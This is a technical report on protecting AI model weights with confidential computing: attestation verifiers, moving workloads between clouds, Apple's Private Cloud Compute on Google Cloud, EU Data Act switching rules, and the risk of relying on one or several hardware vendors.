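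TrustMee, a prototype built on Trustee, moves the platform-specific code out of the verifier. The machine being verified sends its evidence along with the code for checking it, or a reference to that code. The code is a WebAssembly component, a portable program that the verifier runs in a sandbox. The component checks the signatures and returns the claims. The verifier's own code then compares the claims with reference values and signs the result. A chipmaker can therefore add support for a new chip by publishing a component, without anyone having to update the verifiers.

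Letting a machine supply its own examiner is obviously dangerous, since an attacker could send a component that declares every machine genuine. TrustMee has several safeguards against this:

- The verifier computes the component's hash itself and includes it in the result, along with the public key of whoever signed the component. The owner's policy accepts only approved hashes or signers.
- The verifier must choose the policy without relying on anything the component reports. Otherwise a false component could claim to have checked a TDX machine and get its output judged under the TDX rules.
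- A component from an unknown signer can still run, but with no network access and a limit on computation.
- Signatures expire, which limits how long an attacker can reuse an old component with a known flaw.

The researchers measured the overhead over 50 runs per setting on an Intel server, with the component already in memory. Checking SEV-SNP evidence took 3.67 times as long as in ordinary Trustee. Letting the component call the host's cryptographic code cut this to 1.47 times and the added delay to less than 3 ms. These figures imply that ordinary Trustee's check takes about 6 ms at most and that the slower version adds less than 20 ms. TDX and SGX checks were 3.3% and 6.7% faster than Trustee's, but only because the researchers had replaced Intel's library with a faster one. With the same library on both sides, WebAssembly was roughly three times slower. The first use of a component also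 requires compilation, which took about half a second for SEV-SNP, but all these delays are negligible for a developer who is about to load a terabyte of weights.

A more serious limit is that the owner still has to trust whoever wrote the component. If the policy approves a signer such as Intel, Intel can change what counts as valid evidence without asking the owner. If the policy approves an exact hash, the owner has to review every new version. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues leave open how an owner should decide which signers to trust. Their security argument assumes that a component can't escape the sandbox, though they note two past compiler flaws that could have let one do so. They built no GPU component, so the developer could use TrustMee only for the CPU half of the check.

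One of their components reads the policy that controls which containers a VM may run, checks that the policy belongs to that VM, and reports the permitted images and commands as separate claims. Trustee cannot yet do this. Its attestation policy can use only the container policy's hash, which changes whenever the developer changes an image.

### Running the same deployment on several clouds

Running a confidential workload on several clouds requires both a verifier and a way to start the workload inside a confidential VM on each cloud. Several projects provide both. In 2025, Confidential Containers listed support for SEV-SNP and TDX on Azure, with support for AWS and Google Cloud still under development. Edgeless Systems' Contrast runs Kubernetes workloads in confidential VMs and checks them against a manifest that the owner writes. The open-source framework dstack does much the same for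 applications packaged with Docker.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in this approach. A Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a shell inside a confidential VM and read any key stored there. In EnclaveX, Trustee first attests the VM, and then a module in the VM's kernel measures the AI application. A key service in its own TEE releases the decryption key only if the application matches the owner's policy. The module doesn't use features specific to one chipmaker, so the researchers expect it to work with TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA without changes to the application. They tested it only on a single server with TDX and one H200.

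| Running Llama 3.1 8B | Confidential VM and GPU compared with ordinary ones | EnclaveX compared with the confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 35.0% to 62.8% overhead | None measurable |
| Time between tokens | 35.2% to 73.9% overhead | None measurable |
| Time to first token | 11.2% to 38.3% overhead | None measurable |

Nearly all the overhead comes from the hardware protection, because data moving between the CPU and GPU has to be encrypted and copied through shared memory. The overhead shrinks as batches and prompts get larger, since the GPU then spends more of its time computing. The portable layer added no measurable overhead to inference.

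It also added only about 0.015 seconds to an attestation that took 1.16 seconds, though this figure is rough because the spread of the added times was ten times their average. The CPU was a pre-production model, so the researchers had to skip part of the check on Intel's signature. They also skipped the H200 measurements that Trustee did not recognise.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a related problem in the company's c8s system. The hardware measures a whole Kubernetes machine at launch, before anyone knows which containers will run there. Two containers on the same machine therefore have identical attestation, and a key broker that relied on it alone could give one container's key to the other. On any cloud, the owner has to add proof of which container is requesting the key.

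TPMs could also serve as a common layer, since servers from different chipmakers can have one. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a TPM as a second root of trust beside the CPU. The two measure the system independently and produce a joint report, and the TPM protects the stored keys. The owner's certificate authority registers each server in advance, so later checks don't need to follow the chipmaker's certificate chain. A prototype with AMD SEV-SNP improved the efficiency of joint attestation by 24%, but its TPM service for confidential VMs performed 16.47% worse than a standard TPM.

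This design suits an organisation that can register the physical servers. A cloud tenant usually gets a virtual TPM (vTPM) rather than a physical one, so the same rule based on TPM registers could depend on a different company on each of the three clouds.

### A key held outside all three clouds

Suppose the developer with 1 TB of weights on Azure installs Trustee on its own servers and stores the weight key there. The encrypted weights can be stored in any cloud. When an H100 machine starts on Azure, its agent contacts the developer's broker and receives the key if both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation. The developer then moves the work to an H100 machine on Google Cloud.

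| | On Azure | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Weight key and broker | The developer's | No change |
| Rule for releasing the key | CPU and GPU affirming, image M | No change |
| GPU plug-in | NVIDIA | No change |
| CPU plug-in | SEV-SNP with Azure's vTPM | Intel TDX |
| Attestation policy | Reads AMD's report and the vTPM's registers | Reads Intel's report and run-time registers |
| Reference values | Azure's firmware and image M as built for Azure | Google's firmware and image M as built for Google |

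The key's release rule can keep the condition "image M" because Trustee's attestation policy can add a workload identifier to its token. The developer writes one attestation policy per platform, and each policy maps that platform's register values to the same identifier. The developer still has to find out what those registers cover, but can do so before the move and test the policies without changing the release rule.

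Running the verifier also gives the owner the boot-register values that Azure Attestation's sample token omits. According to Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, the evidence from an Azure confidential VM includes those registers and the log of what booted, so an owner who receives it directly can write a condition that accepts only image M. The owner still has to trust Microsoft about any closed-source firmware.

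An outside broker also makes it easier to leave Azure during an outage, because the broker keeps working. The developer needs only a copy of the encrypted weights at the destination and reference values for the machines there.

Moving to AWS would take more work, because Trustee's 2025 list of plug-ins doesn't include one for Nitro's attestation documents. The developer could write one, but would still have to rely on Amazon's attestation of its own machine.

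### What the owner takes on

Critics object to the maintenance these verifiers require. According to *Chapter 3. Configure*, Red Hat's installer creates files that include the broker's settings, the reference values, separate attestation policies for CPUs and GPUs, and a policy for releasing keys. When a cloud updates its firmware, machines with the new version can't get their keys until the owner approves the new measurement. Forgetting to remove an old measurement is worse, because the broker will keep releasing weights to machines with known flaws.

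Some of these decisions are hard to make without information that the chipmaker holds. Google Cloud documents a fault in which GPU attestation can fail because the record at index 9 of the GPU's report doesn't match. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix, and in the meantime customers have to stop the VM completely and start it again. An owner who runs the verifier could tell it to ignore that record, but because NVIDIA's firmware is closed, the owner may have no way of knowing whether this is safe. *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, NVIDIA's companion page to its *Attestation using Local Verifier*, describes NRAS as the most secure option.

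Defenders reply that software can do most of the routine work. Trustee's plug-in for TDX can fetch certificates, revocation lists and security-version data from Intel. Administrators previously had to set up the collection of platform data on each TDX machine separately, but Red Hat has automated this. Deshpande described a common query format called CoSERV, which would let a verifier request reference values from different suppliers in the same way, though Veraison had yet to demonstrate it. The owner still has to decide how long to accept a machine with an outdated security version.

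Availability is a harder problem for a small team. If the broker goes down, a newly started VM cannot get the weights on any cloud, although machines that have already loaded them can keep running. In its template for validated configurations, NVIDIA leaves the broker's redundancy and any external key storage to the operator. The owner can guard against outages by running copies of the broker in several places, which an NRAS customer cannot do with NVIDIA's service. However, each copy needs access to the keys, so the owner has to secure every additional location.

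The broker is also an attractive target, since anyone who takes it over can release every key it holds. Red Hat tells customers to run it on a separate cluster in a trusted environment. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to setting up Trustee for testing, warns that the installation file for version 0.21.0 downloads the newest images rather than the ones for that version. An owner who wants to know exactly which code approves machines has to edit the file to specify fixed image versions.

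One defence is to run the broker in its own confidential VM, as Confidential AI does. In the company's example, a model provider gives a customer an encrypted copy of the weights but keeps control of the release policy. The broker sends the key only to a confidential VM running a specific program with specific settings, so the customer can use the model but not copy it. The owner has to attest the broker before trusting it with any keys, which EnclaveX's users do as their first step. This lets a developer without a secure server room run the broker on rented servers, but the developer then depends on a CPU maker for the broker as well as for the workload.

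Every verifier depends on the chipmakers' certificates, but an owner who runs one can reduce the chipmakers' power to block verification. Red Hat's version of Trustee can check SEV-SNP and TDX evidence without an internet connection, so an outage at AMD or Intel doesn't have to stop the release of a key.

For GPUs, the local method in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still needs NVIDIA's services for reference values and revocation status, but Trustee's local mode does not. However, if NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, a disconnected verifier will keep releasing weights to that GPU until the owner updates the verifier's data.

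## How far confidential workloads can move today

Developers with their own verifier can in principle keep one release rule and write a new attestation policy for each cloud. How well this works depends on what the destination cloud lets a customer check. The evidence comes from one very large move, which Apple announced in June 2026, and several independent evaluations of the public clouds.

### Apple's move to Google Cloud

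Apple's phones and computers run small AI models locally and send harder requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which launched in 2024. For its first two years, PCC ran only on servers with Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple has now extended it to Google Cloud for work such as complex reasoning and operating software tools for the user. According to Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable*, one of Apple's three new server models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, will run there.

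Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements that did not change:

- Stateless computation: a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the protections are technical, so they do not depend on staff following a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: administrators have no way into a running server, even to fix a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot steer one chosen person's requests to a compromised machine.
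- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Apple also kept control of the software. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that has proved it runs code Apple approved, and Google cannot approve code on Apple's behalf. In attestation terms, the phone is the relying party, and Apple decides which measurements it accepts.

Intel CPUs with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode replaced all of Apple's hardware. NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. Google's Titan chip became one of the roots of trust. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes Titan as sitting next to the memory a server boots from, where it can check the boot code.

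These parts were not enough by themselves. An ordinary confidential VM is designed on the assumption that everything outside it is hostile, so the host's software goes unexamined. Apple objected that someone with privileged access to the host might still learn secrets through side channels, such as timing differences, without reading the VM's memory. It therefore applies its transparency and no-access rules to every layer, from the firmware and the host's operating system up to the application. Apple and Google built an open-source host stack specifically for this purpose, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

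Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Entries can be added but not altered, and anyone checking the ledger can detect tampering. It is meant to stop supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips a doctored machine into the fleet. If the ledger lists individual GPUs, it could also show which GPU belongs in which server, a record that the composite attestation draft by Sun and colleagues requires.

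Apple requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for any component that an attacker could use to leak user data. It also divided the software inside the VMs. A separate process reads each network request first, the shared inference software restarts often, and a dedicated confidential VM holds the keys.

The Google machines did not have all of these protections at the start. Apple said it would phase in the full set during a preview over the summer. It also promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers access to live machines, and update its PCC security guide later in 2026. No updated guide appears to have come out by early December.

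Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave the most detailed later account in a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June. *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026) reports that he ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Level 0 relies on policy. Level 1 has sealed, auditable servers with a measured boot, and level 2 adds public transparency and anonymous users. Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware, and reduces how much users must trust the cloud. Krstić said Apple had not lowered its requirements for the move beyond its own data centres. So far, that judgement rests on descriptions by the companies involved.

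### Could a smaller customer repeat it?

Apple has shown that a confidential AI service can move to different chips in another company's data centre and, by its own account, keep equivalent guarantees. Portability also requires that the move take little rework, which Apple has not shown. Two of the world's largest companies had to write new host software and set up a hardware inventory, with help from Intel and NVIDIA.

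Google had good commercial reasons to cooperate with Apple that it would not have with a developer renting a few H100s. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* notes that the two companies signed a multi-year agreement in January 2026 covering AI models and cloud infrastructure. The new Apple models also use technology from Google's Gemini. Jason Andersen, an analyst interviewed by Fierce Network, thought integration with Gemini was as big a reason as any for Apple's move, followed by cost and data-centre expertise.

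Google Cloud customers may not be able to rent even the same hardware. Apple's servers combine TDX with a Blackwell GPU, but Google Cloud's release notes for confidential VMs, up to early September 2026, list no such machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that the project's advances will benefit all Google Cloud customers, but they do not offer the host stack as a product.

The ledger is even harder to copy, because a customer cannot inventory a cloud provider's servers without the provider's help. InfoQ states that no other cloud customer tracks a provider's hardware so independently. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* offers a modest substitute. It shows customers how to check a TDX report, the firmware's integrity, and whether the VM is running on a genuine Google host, but it covers one machine at a time and still relies on what Google says about its fleet.

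Other parts of the design are open to anyone. Google has released open-source kits that encrypt a user's prompt so that only an attested environment can read it. A developer can also imitate Apple's control over software by running a verifier such as Trustee and releasing keys only to approved images. With these tools, a small company could probably reach something like Krstić's level 1 and parts of level 2, but it would have to accept the host software as Google supplies it.

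Apple's case supports having the workload's owner do the verification, because Apple's devices send requests only to servers with approved measurements. It also shows how much the owner depends on the cloud provider, since Apple could not have examined the host without Google's cooperation. Neither company says that a common attestation format made the move easier.

The case is also limited as evidence about model weights. PCC's promises concern users' requests, and Apple built the models together with Google, so the project does not test whether the same design would keep a developer's weights from the cloud that runs them. Apple has kept its own servers running in parallel, so it has a fallback if the arrangement with Google fails.

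### What customers could verify in 2024 and 2025

Everyone else can do only what the public clouds' standard products allow. In *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg tested SEV-SNP VMs on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud on 26 March 2024, combining experiments with the clouds' documentation. They graded each cloud by how far up the stack a customer could verify a VM, from the chip (level 1) through the firmware and kernel to the applications (level 4).

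AWS, Google and Azure each received two grades. The nominal grade applies if the customer trusts the cloud's own software and statements, and all three scored 4. The "trustworthy" grade counts only what the customer can verify without that trust. For software, this means having the source code and being able to rebuild it and get the same measurement. On this grade, AWS scored 2, Google 1 and Azure 0.

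The ranking follows from differences in firmware and reporting that Eisoldt and colleagues also found. AWS scored no higher than 2 because its vTPM runs outside the confidential VM. Azure scored 0 because its stored report did not contain a nonce chosen by the researchers, so they could not rule out a replay of an old report. They also tried to reach AMD's security processor directly by booting a kernel built for SEV-SNP, but this failed.

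Low grades matter because a partial check can provide very little protection. Suppose a key service verifies the chip and the firmware but not the operating system. An attacker who has replaced the operating system can request a report that includes the hash of the attacker's public key. The report is genuine and passes the check. The key service then encrypts the weight key to the attacker's public key, and the attacker can decrypt it on a computer that isn't a TEE. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that in this case the customer is no better off than without attestation.

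They add that an outside verifier, such as Intel's, cannot raise a cloud's trustworthiness grade. This weakens both the chipmakers' case and the owner's, if either is meant as a complete answer. Changing the verifier removes one opportunity for the cloud to lie, but no verifier can examine code the cloud keeps closed or check a kernel the hardware never measured.

A year later, Eisoldt and colleagues extended the comparison to Google's TDX machines and Azure's confidential containers. None of the five products they studied let a customer verify everything inside the TEE. Only Google's TDX machine had measurements that covered enough of the system to identify a particular VM at launch, although Google's closed firmware records the later measurements. The researchers suggest several reasons why cloud providers keep control, including that the law may require them to hand over data, that some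 customers lack the skill to supply their own firmware, and that some mainly want protection from other customers.

In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, a short talk at an IETF meeting in July 2025, Sardar (2025) found the same split between the three clouds. None combined open firmware, a vTPM inside the confidential VM and direct access to raw evidence.

Sardar also pointed out that the customer has to trust the cloud provider about which machine is running the workload and where that machine is. A chip's report can prove that the processor is genuine, but it contains no trustworthy location. A developer who has promised to keep weights in one country therefore relies on the cloud provider to keep that promise, no matter who runs the verifier.

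### The same chip on different clouds

The most direct test of portability is to run the same kind of attestation on several clouds. Suzaki (2026) did this in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, with published scripts for AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and the Japanese provider Sakura. All four offered SEV-SNP, and Azure and Google also offered TDX. On every cloud, attestation could prove that the VM was running on a confidential CPU, but the details of attestation varied even on identical chips.

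With SEV-SNP, Azure again supplied AMD's report differently. AWS uses a signing key derived from a secret that AMD maintains for each cloud provider, while the other clouds use a key specific to each chip. A policy that accepts only certain chips would therefore have no chip-specific key to check on AWS.

The differences were larger with TDX, which has four run-time registers to record what loads after the firmware. Suzaki found values in the first three on Google. On Azure, all four were zero, and the log that would explain them was missing. A developer who wrote a rule for image M using these registers on Google could not reuse it on an Azure TDX machine, although the processor and report format are the same. The developer would have to use Azure's vTPM instead.

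Values that were present could also cause errors. Microsoft's verifier displayed the firmware measurement with its bytes in the opposite order from an open-source parser, so copying the reference value from one tool to the other would lock out a good machine.

The clouds also differed in settings that the CPU's report does not show. Azure lets customers turn Secure Boot on or off after creating a VM, Google fixes the setting at creation, and Sakura did not offer Secure Boot on confidential VMs. Keys that Suzaki stored in the vTPM survived a reboot on three clouds but disappeared on Sakura, so software that needs such a key to unlock its disk would fail there.

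Suzaki warned that these differences could obstruct migration. The differences are a good argument for a common format, which would deal with the byte order and the various ways of fetching a report. However, a format can't supply measurements that a cloud doesn't make. For the empty registers, someone still has to work out what Azure measures instead and write a policy for it, as the owner of a Trustee installation would.

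### Intel TDX with an H100 on Google

None of those studies included a GPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, reports tests on an H100 paired with an Intel CPU. CENSUS used this hardware in April 2025, through a private preview of the Google machine that the developer in the running example would move to.

The testers first checked whether a customer can predict a VM's measurements. They packaged the kernel and its boot settings from an Ubuntu image into one file, started it on Google's cloud, and compared the expected values with those in Intel's report. The register covering the kernel matched exactly. They also matched the firmware measurement using Google's tool, though they could not read all the firmware's source. One register that contained a value in Suzaki's test stayed at zero because this VM started without a conventional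 bootloader. Evidence can therefore change with the boot method, even on the same cloud and type of chip.

The CPU and GPU checks each worked, but Intel's combined check did not work on Google's cloud because of compatibility problems. The testers linked the two themselves:

1. The VM created a key pair and a certificate, and put the certificate's hash in its TDX report along with the client's nonce.
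2. The client checked the report and opened an encrypted connection, confirming that the VM used the same certificate.
3. Over that connection, the VM checked that its GPU was in confidential mode and returned NVIDIA's signed result.
4. The client verified the result and uploaded the workload through the same connection.

A vendor's combined service was unavailable and open tools could replace it, which supports the view that owners should be able to run their own checks. The result still relied on the VM's software to report on the right GPU. CENSUS stressed that the GPU's report covers the firmware NVIDIA's driver loads, but not the driver itself. The CPU side has to measure the driver, because a tampered one could undermine the encrypted link.

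During the tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's verification service and reported it to Intel. CENSUS did not consider the bug malicious, but used it to argue that customers should compare every token with the evidence they submitted. Otherwise, they are trusting the service rather than the hardware. For a small developer, this extra check removes some of the convenience that the chipmakers offer.

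The testers also ran into practical problems. An NVIDIA driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the VM's kernel. They could not divide the H100 between several users, although the chip supports this. Their preview machines usually started within minutes, but ordinary requests for an H100 VM could take up to two weeks. A developer who plans to move a workload during an outage therefore needs reserved GPUs at the destination as well as a working policy.

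### Which gaps have closed

Google made the H100 machine generally available at the end of July 2025. Intel has probably fixed the combined check, since it now documents the check for TDX with H100s, and *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026) lists Hopper GPUs as generally available in Confidential Space.

Progress on firmware has been slower. Google's verification tool appeared soon after the 2024 tests, and Scopelliti and colleagues thought it might raise Google's grade to 2. But it falls short of their stricter standard because customers still can't read and rebuild the source. Microsoft has announced its open-source paravisor only for TDX machines, not for those with H100s. The hypervisor signs Amazon's newer attestation of whole disk images, so AWS's trustworthy grade would stay at 2.

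The table shows the position of the three large clouds in early December 2026, using the evaluations for what nobody appears to have retested.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU TEE | SEV-SNP; Amazon's own Nitro design is an alternative | SEV-SNP, TDX, SGX | SEV, SEV-SNP, TDX |
| Confidential GPUs | None known | H100 with SEV-SNP | H100 with TDX; RTX PRO 6000 with plain SEV |
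| Raw CPU evidence | Yes, with SEV-SNP | Through the vTPM | Yes, with SEV-SNP and TDX |
| Inspectable firmware | Yes, with SEV-SNP | Open-source paravisor with TDX; closed with SEV-SNP when last tested | No, but customers can compare it with Google's values |
| Outside verifiers | Yes for AMD's reports, but the key service has built-in support only for Nitro documents | Yes, but Key Vault requires a particular token structure and certificate | Yes, including Intel's |

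The cloud with the most inspectable firmware has no known confidential GPU. A developer who needs one has to choose between Azure and Google, and both run some closed code inside the TEE. Moving between H100s on Azure and Google is the only way to switch large clouds while keeping a hardware check on both the CPU and the GPU. AMD's GPUs are not yet a substitute, because no public verifier covers them.

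That move is feasible. The developer can keep the same GPU check and gains a fresh CPU report and, with TDX, registers that cover the kernel. The developer also needs to write a new CPU policy, obtain new reference values and test that the wrong image fails. CPU-only workloads can move to more places, though each place needs its own policy.

A workload that stays on one cloud still needs this maintenance. Google Cloud warned in October 2025 that a firmware update had changed the format of AMD's attestation reports and might break customers' parsers. Earlier that year, remote attestation had stopped working on its SEV-SNP and TDX machines with two newer Linux releases, and Google advised customers to use older ones. One advantage of the integrated services is that customers who use the cloud's own verifier can expect the cloud to fix such problems, whereas owners who run a verifier have to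 fix them themselves.

Scopelliti and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the owner starts the VM on a trusted local server, checks everything there, and then transfers the running VM to the cloud through an encrypted channel between the two chips. The owner would control the whole boot process and not need the cloud's measurements of it. SEV-SNP and TDX both support such transfers in principle, but no cloud offered them in 2024. Google's current live migration for confidential VMs works only with plain SEV on certain machine types, and only within Google's own fleet.

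### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU addresses lock-in through the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026). Chapter VI of the Act sets obligations on switching between data processing services, including cloud computing (European Commission, 2025). Providers must remove obstacles to leaving and let customers take their exportable data with them. A contract can require no more than two months' notice, and the switch itself should normally take no more than 30 days.

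The law also limits fees. Providers may currently recover only the direct costs of a switch, and from 12 January 2027 may charge nothing for it (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). These limits cover data transfers to another provider or to the customer's own servers. Customers still pay for their own migration work and may pay for data transfers when they use two clouds in parallel. Keeping a standby copy at a second cloud is closer to parallel use than to switching, so the ban may not help much. In any case, the fee for moving 1 TB is small compared with the cost of rebuilding and testing a key policy.

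The Act requires more of providers that rent out basic infrastructure, such as VMs. They must take reasonable measures to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" at the new provider, meaning that shared features give materially comparable results from the same input. The definition concerns what the service does for the customer, so a model server moved to an unprotected VM could arguably meet it by returning the same answers, even though the VM exposes the model's weights to the host.

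The Act probably covers attestation policies only weakly. The developer wrote the policy and should be able to export its text, but a rule that requires Azure's claims and names Azure's verifier is of little use to Google's key service. The Act does not oblige the old provider to translate the rule or produce equivalent evidence at the destination. It also exempts providers from developing new technology or disclosing trade secrets, so it is unlikely to force Microsoft or Google to open their firmware.

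The Act probably does not cover non-exportable keys either. Hardware security modules block the export of these keys for security, and the Act does not require providers to compromise the security of their service. The provider can also argue that the customer can decrypt the data before leaving, though this does not help if the old key service is down.

Amendments to the EU Data Act are under discussion but had not become law by early December 2026. The Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. SKW Schwarz's *Digital Omnibus* says the proposal keeps the principle of easier switching but narrows its scope. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, a Council text from the summer would expressly allow penalties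 for ending a fixed-term contract early and would exempt smaller providers from some duties under older contracts. Under that text, a developer who has reserved GPUs for several years could still face a large bill for leaving. A draft committee opinion in the European Parliament (2026) warns that broad exemptions would weaken portability rights.

The Act gives some support to the case for a common format. It requires services above basic infrastructure, which probably include managed key services, to be compatible with European interoperability standards once the Commission has listed them. If the Commission listed a standard for attestation results, the large clouds' key services might have to support it. The IETF's format is still a draft, so for now customers have to ask for such support in their contracts. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms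 on data access and use* includes standard clauses for cloud contracts that customers could start from. They could add clauses requiring the provider to publish reference values before each firmware update and to keep the key service available until the switch is complete.

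## Whether several vendors make model weights safer

A developer who can move a workload can leave a platform whose protection has failed. Using several vendors might also make one failure harmless. If a key service released the weights' decryption key only to a machine attested through two vendors' roots of trust, a thief would have to defeat both.

The opposing view is that every extra platform able to obtain the key is another place to steal the weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that running the same program with more operators improves integrity but weakens confidentiality. A single honest operator can reveal that another has altered the results, but any operator that holds the secret can expose it. Confidentiality matters most for model weights because a thief needs only one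 copy.

### Any platform or both roots

The two sides are mostly describing different arrangements. Suppose each platform has a 2% chance per year of a break that exposes its keys, and that the breaks are independent. Nobody knows the true rate, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Weights on three platforms stay safe only if all three hold, so the yearly risk is

$1 - (1 - 0.02)^3 \approx 5.9\%$

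If one platform needs approval from two independent roots, each with the same 2% risk, both have to break in the same year:

$0.02^2 = 0.04\%$

Three platforms of this kind, with six separate roots, have a combined risk of $1 - (1 - 0.0004)^3$, or about 0.12%. Adding a second root to a platform cuts its risk by a factor of 50, but using three such platforms instead of one roughly triples the overall risk.

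A platform counts in this sum if the key policy accepts it, even if nothing runs there. If the developer's key broker always accepts evidence from Azure, Google and AWS, an attacker who can forge evidence for any one of them can request the key. Storing an encrypted copy of the weights in a second cloud adds very little risk by comparison. A developer can therefore prepare to move without taking on the 5.9% by keeping the release rule for the standby cloud switched off.

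The result depends heavily on the assumption that roots fail independently. The second column of results below shows what happens if each root's total risk is still 2%, but 0.5 percentage points of it come from a flaw that breaks every root at once.

| Arrangement | Independent breaks | With a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One platform, one root | 2% | 2% |
| Three platforms, one root each | 5.9% | 4.9% |
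| One platform, two roots | 0.04% | 0.52% |
| Three platforms, two roots each | 0.12% | 0.57% |

The flaw that the vendors share makes the two-root arrangement 13 times riskier. Two roots are still safer than one, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from that flaw.

A CPU report and a GPU report cover different components, and the decrypted weights pass through both, so a break in either can expose them. The two reports therefore don't count as two roots in this sense. If each component has a 2% risk, the total is about 4%. A developer who keeps H100 machines active on both Azure and Google depends on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, which brings the risk back to 5.9%. A flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs could expose the weights on both clouds, so moving between them would not help. A second root helps only if both vendors vouch for the same component, as Apple requires for parts that could leak user data.

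### Attacks that need physical access

Two attacks from autumn 2025 show that different vendors' products can fail together. In the Battering RAM attack, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham defeated protections from both Intel and AMD with a device they built for less than 50 euros. A month later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to newer processors.

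| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation as a result |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Intel's reply | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| AMD's reply | Out of scope, no fix planned | Out of scope, no fix planned |

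Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and Xeon 6 as affected by that attack, and says Battering RAM affects only the third generation of Xeon Scalable. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gives the company's position on Battering RAM. The only public account of NVIDIA's response to TEE.fail seems to be Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, which reports that NVIDIA had acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement.

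In attacks by Chuang and colleagues, valid signatures from two vendors gave no more security than the weaker one. On Intel machines with a fully trusted, up-to-date status, they obtained the keys that certify attestation reports and could then sign false reports. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential VM. With a false CPU report, they also passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran AI workloads with no protection, without breaking NVIDIA's GPUs directly.

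Intel and AMD were both vulnerable because their server processors encrypt memory in a similar way. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a design that lets Intel's server processors protect up to 1 TB of memory. Intel's older client chips protected only 512 MB, but with stronger guarantees. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with a microcode update, so they will remain vulnerable.

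The researchers also took an application's key directly from protected memory, without forging any report. A second root of trust can keep an impostor from getting the weight key, but it can't protect weights on a genuine machine whose memory encryption has failed. Splitting the secret so that no single machine holds all of it would help, but the Ritual essay warns that this is much slower and adds a lot of network traffic.

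The seriousness of this risk depends on who has physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Someone attacking a server at Google or Microsoft would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks and install it on a live machine, which would be hard to do unnoticed, according to the Ritual essay. The essay describes secret government orders to cloud companies, which need no break-in, as a greater concern. That risk is also shared across vendors, because AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all belong to American companies.

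### Flaws in one chipmaker's firmware

Firmware flaws usually affect one chipmaker at a time, so they are better evidence for using several vendors. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported several vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware that affected every confidential VM using TDX. An attacker with privileged control of the host could have bypassed attestation checks or decrypted a customer's memory. Google rated the severity as high. The bulletin does not list AMD machines as affected.

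In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP that could be exploited without physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, it gave a malicious host full read and write access to a VM's memory and let the host forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. Google rated the flaw medium. An earlier review of TDX by Google and Intel found a flaw that, according to CRN's *Intel*, would have let an untrusted operator compromise TDX completely.

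Serious flaws are evidently much more common than once in 50 years per vendor. The 2% in the arithmetic is for the rarer case where someone exploits a flaw before the cloud provider fixes it, and there is little public evidence about how often that happens.

The ability to leave would have done little for customers in either case. Google had already patched its servers when it published the bulletins, so customers who learned of the flaws from them no longer had a reason to leave. A second root that did not depend on the flawed firmware could have blocked a forged report while the flaws were still secret, which is a good reason to value it more highly than the ability to leave.

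### Diverted connections

Flaws in the protocol that connects a machine to its verifier can affect every vendor's hardware. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, lets a server prove its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds TEE evidence, so that a key service can confirm it is talking to an approved VM. The evidence must be bound to that particular connection, or the key service may check one machine and send the key to another.

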